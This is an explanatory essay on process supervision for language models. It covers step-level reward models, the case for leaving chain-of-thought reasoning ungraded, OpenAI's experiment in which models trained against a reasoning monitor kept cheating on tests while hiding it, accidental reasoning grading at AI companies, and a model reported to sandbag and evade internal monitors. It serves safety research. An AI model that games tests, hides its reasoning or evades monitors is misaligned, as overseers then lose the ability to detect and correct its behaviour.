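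The experiment doesn't fully support the claim about training, because the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the step scores. Lightman and colleagues kept it fixed and used the reward model only to choose among its solutions. They had already trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained it for one pass on its own solutions to training problems, which they had selected by final answer, to teach it to write one step per line.

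The study shows that step labels make a better judge of finished solutions, but it doesn't show what happens to a model's reasoning when that judge supplies the reward. The GSM8K experiments did train the model that writes the solutions on step scores, and its trace error was about the same as with an outcome reward model (3.8% against 3.4%).

### Does learning need step labels?

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether final answers alone carry enough information to learn from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that they do under certain assumptions. The paper studies offline learning, in which the developer has a fixed collection of solutions. Process supervision provides a reward for every step, while outcome supervision provides only the sum of those rewards for each solution.

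The method estimates the missing step rewards. It compares functions that assign a reward to each step and picks the one whose summed rewards best match the known totals. The developer then trains the model as if these estimates were real step labels.

Errors can cancel, since a candidate could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still match the total. But if a situation occurs often in the data, many solutions pass through it with different steps before and after. For the totals to match in all of them, the errors before the situation must add up to nearly the same amount every time, and so must the errors after it. The errors therefore can't add up to much when a newly trained model combines the same steps in a new order.

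With high probability, the error in estimating a new model's average total reward is at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of candidate functions and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of the new model's probability of taking a step to that of the model that produced the data. If solutions have twice as many steps, the guarantee requires eight times as many solutions.

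Learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage term C, so outcome supervision is no worse in this respect. In their ICML paper, Jia and colleagues conclude that experimental gaps between the two methods probably come from the algorithms used rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

This equivalence means less for language models than it seems to. A model's situation at any point is everything it has written so far, so two different solutions hardly ever reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of a related training method, that C then measures how well the data cover entire solutions, and that it can be exponentially larger. Process supervision has the same problem, so the equivalence still holds, but both guarantees are weak.

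The theorem also concerns the total reward, not whether each step is true. If the total reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the swapped dropout chain earns full reward, and a method that recovers step rewards from such totals has no basis for marking down the chain's second step.

The result ignores factors that grow moderately with the number of steps, and these can matter in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly n / ln n, where n is now the number of steps. This factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, if the chain contains no redundant steps.

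Learning from outcomes alone is harder online, when the model gathers new data as it trains. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step task in which a learner that receives only outcome rewards needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With step rewards, the number grows roughly as d². They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when the task has good enough coverage, so the exponential gap affects only some tasks.

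### The turn to final answers

In practice, training has moved towards rewards that a program can verify, such as a matching answer or code that passes its tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that these methods mainly evaluate the result rather than the process. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), DeepSeek-R1's precursor, R1-Zero, learned to reason only from automatic checks of the answer's accuracy and format.

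DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and gave them up for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Outside mathematics, it is hard to say what counts as one step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also argued that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training exploits flaws in the scorer, and that developers would have to keep retraining the scorer.

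The evidence of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) comes from a reward model for helpfulness, not a process reward model. A model trained with a helpfulness scorer can learn to write responses that score well but that people don't prefer. A process reward model is also a trained network with flaws, so the same worry applies, but this evidence doesn't justify the word "inevitably". The GSM8K experiments showed no obvious sign of the problem, though five rounds of training may have been too few for it to appear.

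Researchers at Amazon have proposed a way to combine step scores with the correctness of the final answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that step scores can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method shifts the step scores of all the wrong solutions to a problem so that they average zero. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would become 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The scores still rank the wrong solutions against one another, but on average these solutions receive no reward for fluent reasoning.

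### Where step scores come from now

Researchers still widely use process reward models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers applications in mathematics, code, text, robotics, software agents and tasks that combine text with images. *VeriBound* (2026) adds a model for financial reasoning and one that consults external tools while it checks. Process reward models supply rewards in training, pick the best of several solutions, and help a model find the step it should rewrite.

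However, human labels are no longer the usual source of the scores. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) attributes this to the cost of annotation. Instead, a language model can judge each step. The Math-Shepherd project introduced another method, in which a model continues from each step many times and the step is scored by how often the model reaches the right answer.

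A score from such continuations measures the chance of ending with the right answer, as an outcome reward model does. Researchers still call the result a process reward model because it scores steps. But a wrong step can score well. If the model often continues from the swapped pill figure by swapping the placebo figure too, many continuations end in the right answer, 5, and the second step gets a high score.

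Jia and colleagues found another fault in this approach. Training a model to maximise the sum of its chances of success at every step can make it do worse on the real task. They construct a case in which the loss in reward is at least a third of the maximum. They also prove that using the advantage instead avoids this. The advantage of a step is how much better the expected result is after that step than before it. The sum of the advantages over a solution measures how much a model improves on the one that produced the continuations, so maximising that sum is the same as maximising the reward.

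In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) score steps without annotators or continuations. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A step scores high if the router strongly favours the experts it picks, especially at the start of the step, and does so steadily. A separate process reward model then learns to predict the scores. At answer time, the reward model finds the lowest-scoring step, and the answering model rewrites its solution from there. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method beat the best competing process reward model by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on each of five fairly small models.

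Such a score is closer to a measure of confidence than a check of the facts. Deng and colleagues did find that it correlates with the judgements of existing process reward models in nearly all their tests. But a model that confidently misreads which group lost 18 people could still give its misreading a high score, whereas an annotator with the trial report would not.

### What a high score leaves open

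A process reward model with good labels works well specifically for checking whether each step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. This is valuable where people use the reasoning itself. For example, a student who gets the right answer with wrong steps learns the wrong method.

Grading each written step requires a grader who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can optimise a layout by measuring its power consumption and area, without anyone understanding why the layout works. Grading the design step by step would take detailed expert knowledge, perhaps including knowledge that no expert has yet.

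A high score on the written steps does not show what the model computed without writing it down. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place inside the network. They consider this especially important where a model might deceive. Training on the scores puts pressure on the written text but does not grade the unwritten computation directly.

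A step can also be correct without the model having used it. The last two steps of the sound chain about dropout would get high scores even if the model had reached 5 points before it wrote either of them.

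## The case for reading the written reasoning without grading it

Training on step scores rewards a model for writing steps that the grader rates highly. To avoid this, some researchers want developers to keep the written reasoning out of the reward and only read it, both during training and after release.

### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

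The argument starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and results from a late layer can't go back to an early one. If a calculation has more successive stages than the stack has room for, the model has to use its text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back while it produces the next tokens. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand what they write.

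The severe harms that worry these researchers, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably require long planning. If so, some of the plan should appear in the model's written reasoning. Models can do easier tasks without writing anything down, though many write out their reasoning anyway. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker basis for safety because training could change it.

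When the reward depends only on the final answer, training changes the reasoning only in ways that help the model reach rewarded answers. Suppose a model working on the dropout question can't find the placebo figure and writes that it will guess 12. Anyone who reads this learns that the answer is a guess. If a grader lowers the reward for such lines, the model can raise its score by searching harder or by guessing without saying so, and training favours whichever is easier to learn. If the model learns to guess without saying so, the answer is no better, and readers can no longer tell from the reasoning that it is a guess.

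Developers already use written reasoning this way. It has helped them catch models exploiting faulty tests, find bugs in evaluations, and notice when a model recognises that it is being tested. A monitor, usually another language model, does most of the reading and flags anything suspicious.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can leave the part that matters out of its written reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They don't ask for an absolute ban on grading, because they find it plausible that some forms of process supervision could make models much safer, and in that case a small loss of readability might be worth it. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

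### OpenAI's experiment

The main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of both reading and grading a model's written reasoning.

The researchers first read the reasoning of an advanced model while it was learning to write code that passes tests. During training, the model found two ways to get the reward without doing the work, and both spread to nearly all the tasks. One ended the test run early, and the other skipped tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could check how many cases a monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older model that was much worse at programming than the model it monitored.

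| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average of the two | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final output and written reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of the monitor's alarms that the text search confirmed. It understates the monitor's accuracy, since the monitor also looked for other kinds of cheating. The share of cheating the monitor caught may overstate its ability, however, because both exploits were common and simple. The researchers say they found few exploits that the monitor had missed, but they did not search systematically.

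They then made a monitor's judgment part of the reward. For this experiment they trained a less advanced model, which was able to edit the tests but was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of such edits. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated more and more as training went on, but it was open about this in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

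In the other version, the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training, it produced more honest solutions and cheated no more than before. With further training, it cheated less often than the model trained on tests alone, but still at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter instead of a reward. A model wrote up to 32 solutions to a task, and the filter kept the first one the monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating became more and more common in the accepted solutions of the model trained against the monitor. The rate stayed low for the model trained on tests alone, but midway through training that model often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

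A developer who could measure cheating directly would know when to stop grading the reasoning. Baker and colleagues could measure it because they designed tasks that were easy to cheat on in a way a program could detect. Real tasks seldom allow this, so Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning ungraded and accepting somewhat worse or more expensive models, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax.

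This experiment is a strong warning, but about a fairly narrow case. The monitor used in the reward saw only the reasoning, not the code, and Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple were possible only for that reason. The experiment also tested only a penalty for signs of cheating, whereas the annotators who label steps in mathematics judge whether a step is correct. A wrong step usually hurts the answer as well, so the easiest way to satisfy a good step grader is often to write a correct step. But a plan to cheat helps the model pass the tests, so the model can do better by keeping the plan and leaving it out of the written reasoning.

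The distinction between a filter and a reward matters for mathematics too. Lightman and colleagues used step scores only as a filter, which puts no training pressure on a model's reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained on step scores but didn't measure whether a monitor could still tell from the steps what the model was about to do.

Baker and colleagues count adding a monitor to the reward as a form of process supervision. They cite Ought's phrase "safety by construction" and argue that this traditional view is too simple if grading can make reasoning less informative. They suggest developers might grade only part of the reasoning, but did not test this.

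### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026 two companies found that they had accidentally graded their models' reasoning. Anthropic disclosed its case first. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the written reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases a reward model trained on preferences also received the reasoning. The error affected only tasks on graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

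Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the finished model's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing. In one of its tests, a model has to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. It was also more capable in general, so the rise can't be attributed to the error alone.

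Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read the reasoning. The one exception it names, besides the error, is that some examples the model learned to imitate had passed through filters that could read the examples' reasoning. Anthropic says it keeps its monitors separate from training, as a researcher does with a test set. It does use what the monitors find to decide what to fix, so they influence training indirectly.

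Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second independent incident. It describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.

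Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, provided the checker knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is about one in 4,000. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so Redwood doesn't take the errors as typical of the company's safety work.

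In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect when reasoning had been graded, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's disclosure and assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, in some of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded attempts saw the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

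OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. It compared graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. Its measure of monitorability stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no change in that measure. In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models, and the experiments didn't produce the changes OpenAI was looking for.

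Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still worries about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. With 1.5% of attempts affected, that would be about 15 in every million attempts (the review's figure is ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the probability that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

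Neither comparison would detect such an effect. Graders that couldn't see the reasoning also disagreed with one another when OpenAI changed the wording of their instructions, so a change in 1% of the scores would be too small to distinguish from that disagreement. Even 1% is a lot in a very large training run. Redwood guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the reasoning could have changed the scores on 1.5 billion of them.

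These incidents fit with the early part of Baker and colleagues' experiment, where light pressure did no visible harm, but they provide little evidence about heavier pressure. The graders in the incidents also seem to have paid little attention to the reasoning, whereas the monitor in the experiment judged only the reasoning.

### Measuring monitorability

A developer needs a way to measure monitorability before saying that it "stayed the same". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. The result therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a better monitor can predict more from the same text.

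This is a more modest goal than faithfulness, the degree to which the visible reasoning produced the answer. Reasoning can leave out most of what happened inside the model and still reveal that the model is about to cheat. It can also contain the relevant information in a form that a particular monitor can't use. Baker and colleagues give the example of reasoning written in French and a monitor that reads only English.

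OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that this change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which one the model used.
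- Outcome-property tests use tasks where a program can detect a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding test, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

The charts show g-mean², which is the monitor's true positive rate (how often it flags cases that have the property) multiplied by its true negative rate (how often it leaves alone cases that don't). A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and leaves 80% of the honest work alone scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

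In almost every test, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning on answers did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warns that larger runs might. Some kinds of reasoning were much harder to monitor than others, and monitorability was very low on a set of ethical judgements that tests whether models change their answers to agree with the user.

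Larger models can do more of the work inside the network before they write each token. To see whether this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models that differed by a factor of 100 in the computing power used for their initial training. It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, keeping similar ability and improving monitorability. This takes more computation for each answer. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

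These tests work best when models misbehave, because a monitor has few cases to catch if a model seldom cheats in them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

OpenAI also studies the related property of controllability, a model's ability to deliberately change its own reasoning. A model that could do this well might mislead a monitor even if nobody had ever graded its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI first reported a controllability score with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reasoning models almost always failed at the task.

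### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse on both measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model is harder to monitor, better at controlling its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

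OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But monitorability also dropped in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the drop a "substantial decrease". Another passage, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that OpenAI tested the model both with and without pushing it to evade monitors.

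A model is difficult to assess if it misbehaves less but its reasoning is harder to read, because part of the evidence that it misbehaves less comes from reading that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tells readers to weigh the lack of observed failures against the limits of the company's monitoring. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning and actions of all Astra models that use tools inside the company. It calls monitorable reasoning a core research goal, and says the results underline the need for ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading the reasoning.

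The safety overview gives no cause for the decline, so it is not good evidence that grading was responsible. The model's design may be the cause instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, and Korbak and colleagues had listed such designs among the threats to monitorability. The experts Fortune spoke to did not necessarily think the loops had made Astra harder to monitor. They mainly feared that other companies would go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A promise not to grade written reasoning doesn't help much if a new design lets models do without it.

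### Training that restores the signal

Other research suggests that leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough, and may not always be the best policy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) that reasoning can stop being useful to a monitor even when no reward depends on it. They also found that an extra reward could keep the reasoning useful while they trained a model against a monitor.

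The reward is for reasoning that carries information about the output. For one question, the developer samples a group of *n* attempts, each with its reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is

(1/|o_i|) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where x is the question, |o_i| is the length of the output, p is the probability the model gives to the output, and the sum runs over the reasoning of all n attempts. Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the term is zero, because reading the reasoning tells the monitor nothing new about the answer.

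The follow-up *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) used this reward on its own to repair models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The training concentrated on the least informative attempts. It also penalised changes to which output follows from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage the model from giving words a private meaning.

The models were damaged in several ways before the repair. In one test, a small model had been trained to pass coding tests while avoiding a monitor. In another, a larger model had learned from documents to deny product defects to customers, and was then given documents about a monitor that would look for such reasoning. The table gives the results before and after the repair.

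| Source of the damage | Bad behaviour | Share of it that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a monitor | Code that cheats: 86.3% before, 26.6% after | 1.4% before, 37.4% after |
| Documents about a monitor | Denial of a real defect: 55.6% before, 24.5% after | 39.5% before, 93.1% after |

The researchers also repaired a model that had learned to write shorter reasoning to save computation. On a set of hard science questions, the repair restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

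The paper's summary says that the method restores "most or all" of what was lost. This is generous, given the mathematics result and a coding monitor that still misses more than 60% of the cheating. The researchers also damaged these models on purpose, and they say it is still unclear whether the method works for failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

Still, the result complicates the rule that no reward should depend on the reasoning. This reward changes the reasoning directly, but unlike Baker and colleagues' monitor, it involves no judgement of whether the text looks good or bad, so the model has no particular reader to please. A developer might reasonably forbid rewards for reasoning that looks safe and still allow rewards for reasoning that is informative.

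### Does the warning apply to a split task?

Baker and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning within single runs, not on a task divided among several calls. We can therefore only infer whether their warning extends to decomposition, and the answer differs between parts of the practice.

The risk that a model learns to write for the checker hardly applies when the supervisor uses the results of the model calls only to improve the program, as Reppert and colleagues did. The model's weights don't change. The developer might still favour prompts whose traces look good, but this pressure is much weaker than thousands of rounds of training.

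The argument against grading does apply when ratings of the subtasks are used to train the model, as in Wu and colleagues' work on book summaries. The harm depends on what the rater can check. If the dropout call returns 18 and 12, a rater with the trial report can look up both numbers, so the surest way for the model to get a good rating is to report them correctly. If the call also returns a sentence such as "I checked the whole report and found no earlier withdrawals", the rater may have no practical way to check it. Training on approval would then reward the sentence whether or not it is true.

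Baker and colleagues' model produced reasoning, which the monitor graded, and code, which the tests graded, so it could change its reasoning without changing its code. This feature of the experiment carries over less well to split tasks. In the three-call version of the dropout question, the computation call gets only the numbers that the supervisor approved, so the dropout call can't pass on anything different. This protection disappears if the calls can also act directly, for example by editing shared files. A supervisor who rates only a call's report on its edits is then much like a monitor that can't see the code.

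Each call may also write reasoning before its output. A supervisor could grade the output and leave the reasoning for a monitor, which would be one way to follow Baker and colleagues' suggestion of grading only part of the process. But the same weights produce both, so rewards for outputs can also change the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues warn. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which models trained only on their outputs learned to obscure their reasoning, even on new tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading has. Splitting a task gives the developer more outputs to grade, and so more opportunities for spillover.

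Splitting a task also weakens the argument that models need to write their reasoning down. That argument applies to tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and splitting is meant to make each subtask easy. A model that only has to find two numbers in a paragraph may not need any written reasoning. The results passed between calls then serve the purpose that written reasoning serves in a single call. The supervisor's checks help keep these results readable, but if the supervisor's ratings also train the model, the results are no longer the ungraded record that Korbak and colleagues want to preserve.

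## Why both practices are called process supervision

Researchers use the name "process supervision" for both rating subtasks and grading written steps, although the two can affect a model differently. Some argue that they are a single practice applied to larger or smaller pieces of work.

### One method at two scales

The best argument for this view is that a language model picks each token based on the text so far. One call that writes five lines is therefore equivalent to five calls that write one line each, as long as every call receives all the earlier text. The five-line answer about dropout rates is then also a task split into five subtasks. Uesato and colleagues relied on this when they treated each line as a separate training episode. They describe each line as an action, and the problem plus all earlier lines as the model's observation. In a footnote, they add that the contrast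 between process and outcome feedback applies to any sequence of actions. They write about reasoning steps only because a GSM8K problem involves no other kind of action.

They also apply the label to larger pieces of work. They count Wu and colleagues' book summaries as process-based feedback, and they describe the 2018 training method behind Ought's ideas as learning to approximate a "tree of reasoning steps". WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, works in units between a line of arithmetic and a chapter summary in size. Each unit is a browser action, such as running a search or quoting a passage. *AGISF Week 4* (2023), notes from an AI safety course session in Paris, lists what the model reads before each action: the question, the quotes collected so far, its earlier actions, the current page, and the number of actions left.

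Another argument is that a model can also do the work of dividing the task. Ought writes that "task decomposition is another subtask, after all", and expects systems to scale better if they split tasks as they go. Suppose a model starts the dropout question by writing, "First find the group sizes, then the dropouts, then compute the two rates." This sentence is a step of written reasoning, and if a program sends each part to a new call, it is also the decomposition. A supervisor who grades it is then doing both kinds of process supervision.

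Existing techniques come close to this. In least-to-most prompting, a model breaks a problem into easier ones and solves them in order, using the earlier answers. *AGISF Week 4* reports that on SCAN, a test of turning simple commands into sequences of actions, GPT-3 scored 99.7% with this method and 16.2% with ordinary written reasoning.

Both practices also help locate mistakes, because each step gets feedback. *Process Oversight*, a section of an AI safety textbook from the French research centre CeSIA, gives the example of a chess player who makes many good moves and still loses. The result alone doesn't show which move was the mistake, but feedback on each move does. The same holds for lines of algebra and calls in a program. CeSIA accordingly calls chain of thought a technique within the broader framework of task decomposition.

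The argument works for feedback, since a supervisor can judge pieces of any size. But one call is equivalent to five only if each call receives everything written before it, and developers who split a task usually withhold some of that text on purpose. In the dropout example, the computation call gets four numbers and no trial report. A chain of written reasoning is therefore a special kind of split, in which nothing is withheld from any part. CeSIA's own definition of task decomposition requires subtasks that a model can handle independently. The group-size and dropout calls meet this requirement, but the lines of a chain don't, because the model reads all the earlier lines before it writes the next.

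### How the phrase moved from subtasks to lines

The idea of process supervision is older than the phrase, and Reppert and colleagues trace it to Paul Christiano's 2016 essay on approval-directed agents, which choose actions that an overseer would approve of. In 2022 Ought defined process-based systems as built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Later authors could take up either the task decomposition or the supervision of reasoning steps.

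The table lists later uses of the phrase. It includes a version by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which Byrnes reconstructed in 2023. Karnofsky linked to Ought's essay in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). In the most recent entry, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "verifiable process supervision" and argue that training on final outcomes can raise accuracy while leaving the reasoning inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent.

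| Date | Text | What the supervisor grades | What "supervise" means there |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ought | The parts of a divided task | People demonstrate each part, or judge whether it does its own job |
| November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues | Lines of written reasoning | Train on human-written solutions or on labels for each line |
| January 2023 | Reppert and colleagues | The output of each call | The developer checks the calls and changes the program |
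| May 2023 | OpenAI | Lines of written reasoning | Reward each correct line |
| July 2023 | Byrnes, on Karnofsky's version | A proposed action, before anyone carries it out | Train on an auditor's opinion of the proposal |
| Undated | CeSIA | The parts of a divided task in the definition, lines of a maths solution in the example | Give feedback on every intermediate step |
| 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | Written reasoning, including its length and style | Shape the reasoning directly in training |
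| 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Written reasoning | Train for sound reasoning as well as correct answers |

Ought used "reasoning steps" to mean subtasks, as its examples show. In one example, a question-answering system, the process-based version has developers separately train one network to turn questions into web searches, another to pick out relevant extracts, and a third to shorten long answers. In the outcome-based version, they train a single network to go from question to answer. WebGPT falls between the two, because it learns whatever searches lead to highly rated answers instead of copying human searches.

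Jonathan Uesato connects this usage to the next one. Ought thanked him for comments on a draft of its essay, and seven months later he was the first author of the DeepMind paper on word problems. Uesato and colleagues cite Ought's essay for the distinction and believe their paper is the first empirical one to discuss it. They chose GSM8K partly because it already contained written solutions, and they used only one dataset because finding qualified annotators for each new subject is expensive. So supervision shifted from subtasks to lines of text at least partly for practical reasons.

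OpenAI's 2023 announcement cites Uesato and colleagues for the comparison with outcome supervision but doesn't mention Ought or splitting tasks. Someone who first met the term "process supervision" there would have no reason to connect it with dividing a literature review among several model calls.

Reppert and colleagues, writing at Ought a few months before that announcement, still covered both uses. They define process supervision as training or deploying language models in ways that rely on intermediate steps people can understand. Their survey table lists 35 works, 25 of them in a column for decompositions. The paper by Uesato and colleagues appears only in the column for training.

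The definition doesn't require anyone to grade the intermediate steps, so the survey also includes the Self-Taught Reasoner, which has a model write reasoning and then trains it on the chains that ended in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues used the same method in their experiments as their main example of *outcome* supervision. Both papers describe the method correctly, because "process" in the survey means that the model writes readable reasoning, while in Uesato and colleagues' paper it means that the feedback concerns each step of that reasoning.

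CeSIA's textbook closely follows Ought's definition, then illustrates it with a screenshot of the interface OpenAI's annotators used to grade lines of mathematics. Its chapter overview, however, lists task decomposition and process oversight as separate concepts. Courses also differ in whether they group the two practices. *Unit 4* from BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses, is called "Task decomposition for scalable oversight", where scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI on work too hard for them to judge unaided. Its reading list puts a text on chain-of-thought prompting next to material on book summaries and on Christiano's training method. *Week 5* from MAIA, a student group at MIT, groups task decomposition with other ways of helping overseers judge hard tasks, and covers reading a model's chain of thought separately.

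Korbak and colleagues widen the meaning again. They cite the two mathematics studies for the term, but also apply it to training a model to reason more briefly, follow a certain style or avoid offensive content. None of these has much to do with whether the reasoning is correct. For example, a penalty for long reasoning could remove correct steps, and a model could learn to avoid offensive language while still making the same mistakes.

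### Judging a proposal before anyone acts on it

Karnofsky's version allows the AI hours of thinking that no supervisor can read, which would defeat the purpose of both practices. Byrnes understood this only after many hours and a 7,000-word exchange of comments. In his reconstruction, the AI thinks without internet access or contact with people, though it may use a saved copy of the web. It then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email. In a small share of cases, people pause the run, judge how reasonable the proposal looks, and use that judgement to train the AI before anyone carries out the proposal. The training adjusts only what the AI did since its previous proposal. The training signal therefore never depends on real-world consequences, such as an email gaining the AI money or influence. In January 2025 Byrnes noted that the idea had acquired another name, MONA, for "myopic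 optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA* (2025) rewards each action with the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training raises this sum one action at a time, so the foresight comes from the overseer. The AI can still learn to make a single proposal look better than it is, but training gives it no reason to set up tricks that take several actions to succeed, which are harder for an overseer to catch.

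### Why mathematics hides the difference

Lines of working and subtasks are easiest to confuse in mathematics, where most of the well-known experiments took place. The line "120 − 18 = 102" has one correct result, and a grader can check it without reading anything else. A developer could give the same subtraction to a separate model call and check the answer in the same way, so the line is very nearly a subtask.

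In mathematics, what each call receives also matters little. A grade-school word problem is a few sentences long, so every call could read all of it, and a split that controls which paragraphs each call reads would be no use.

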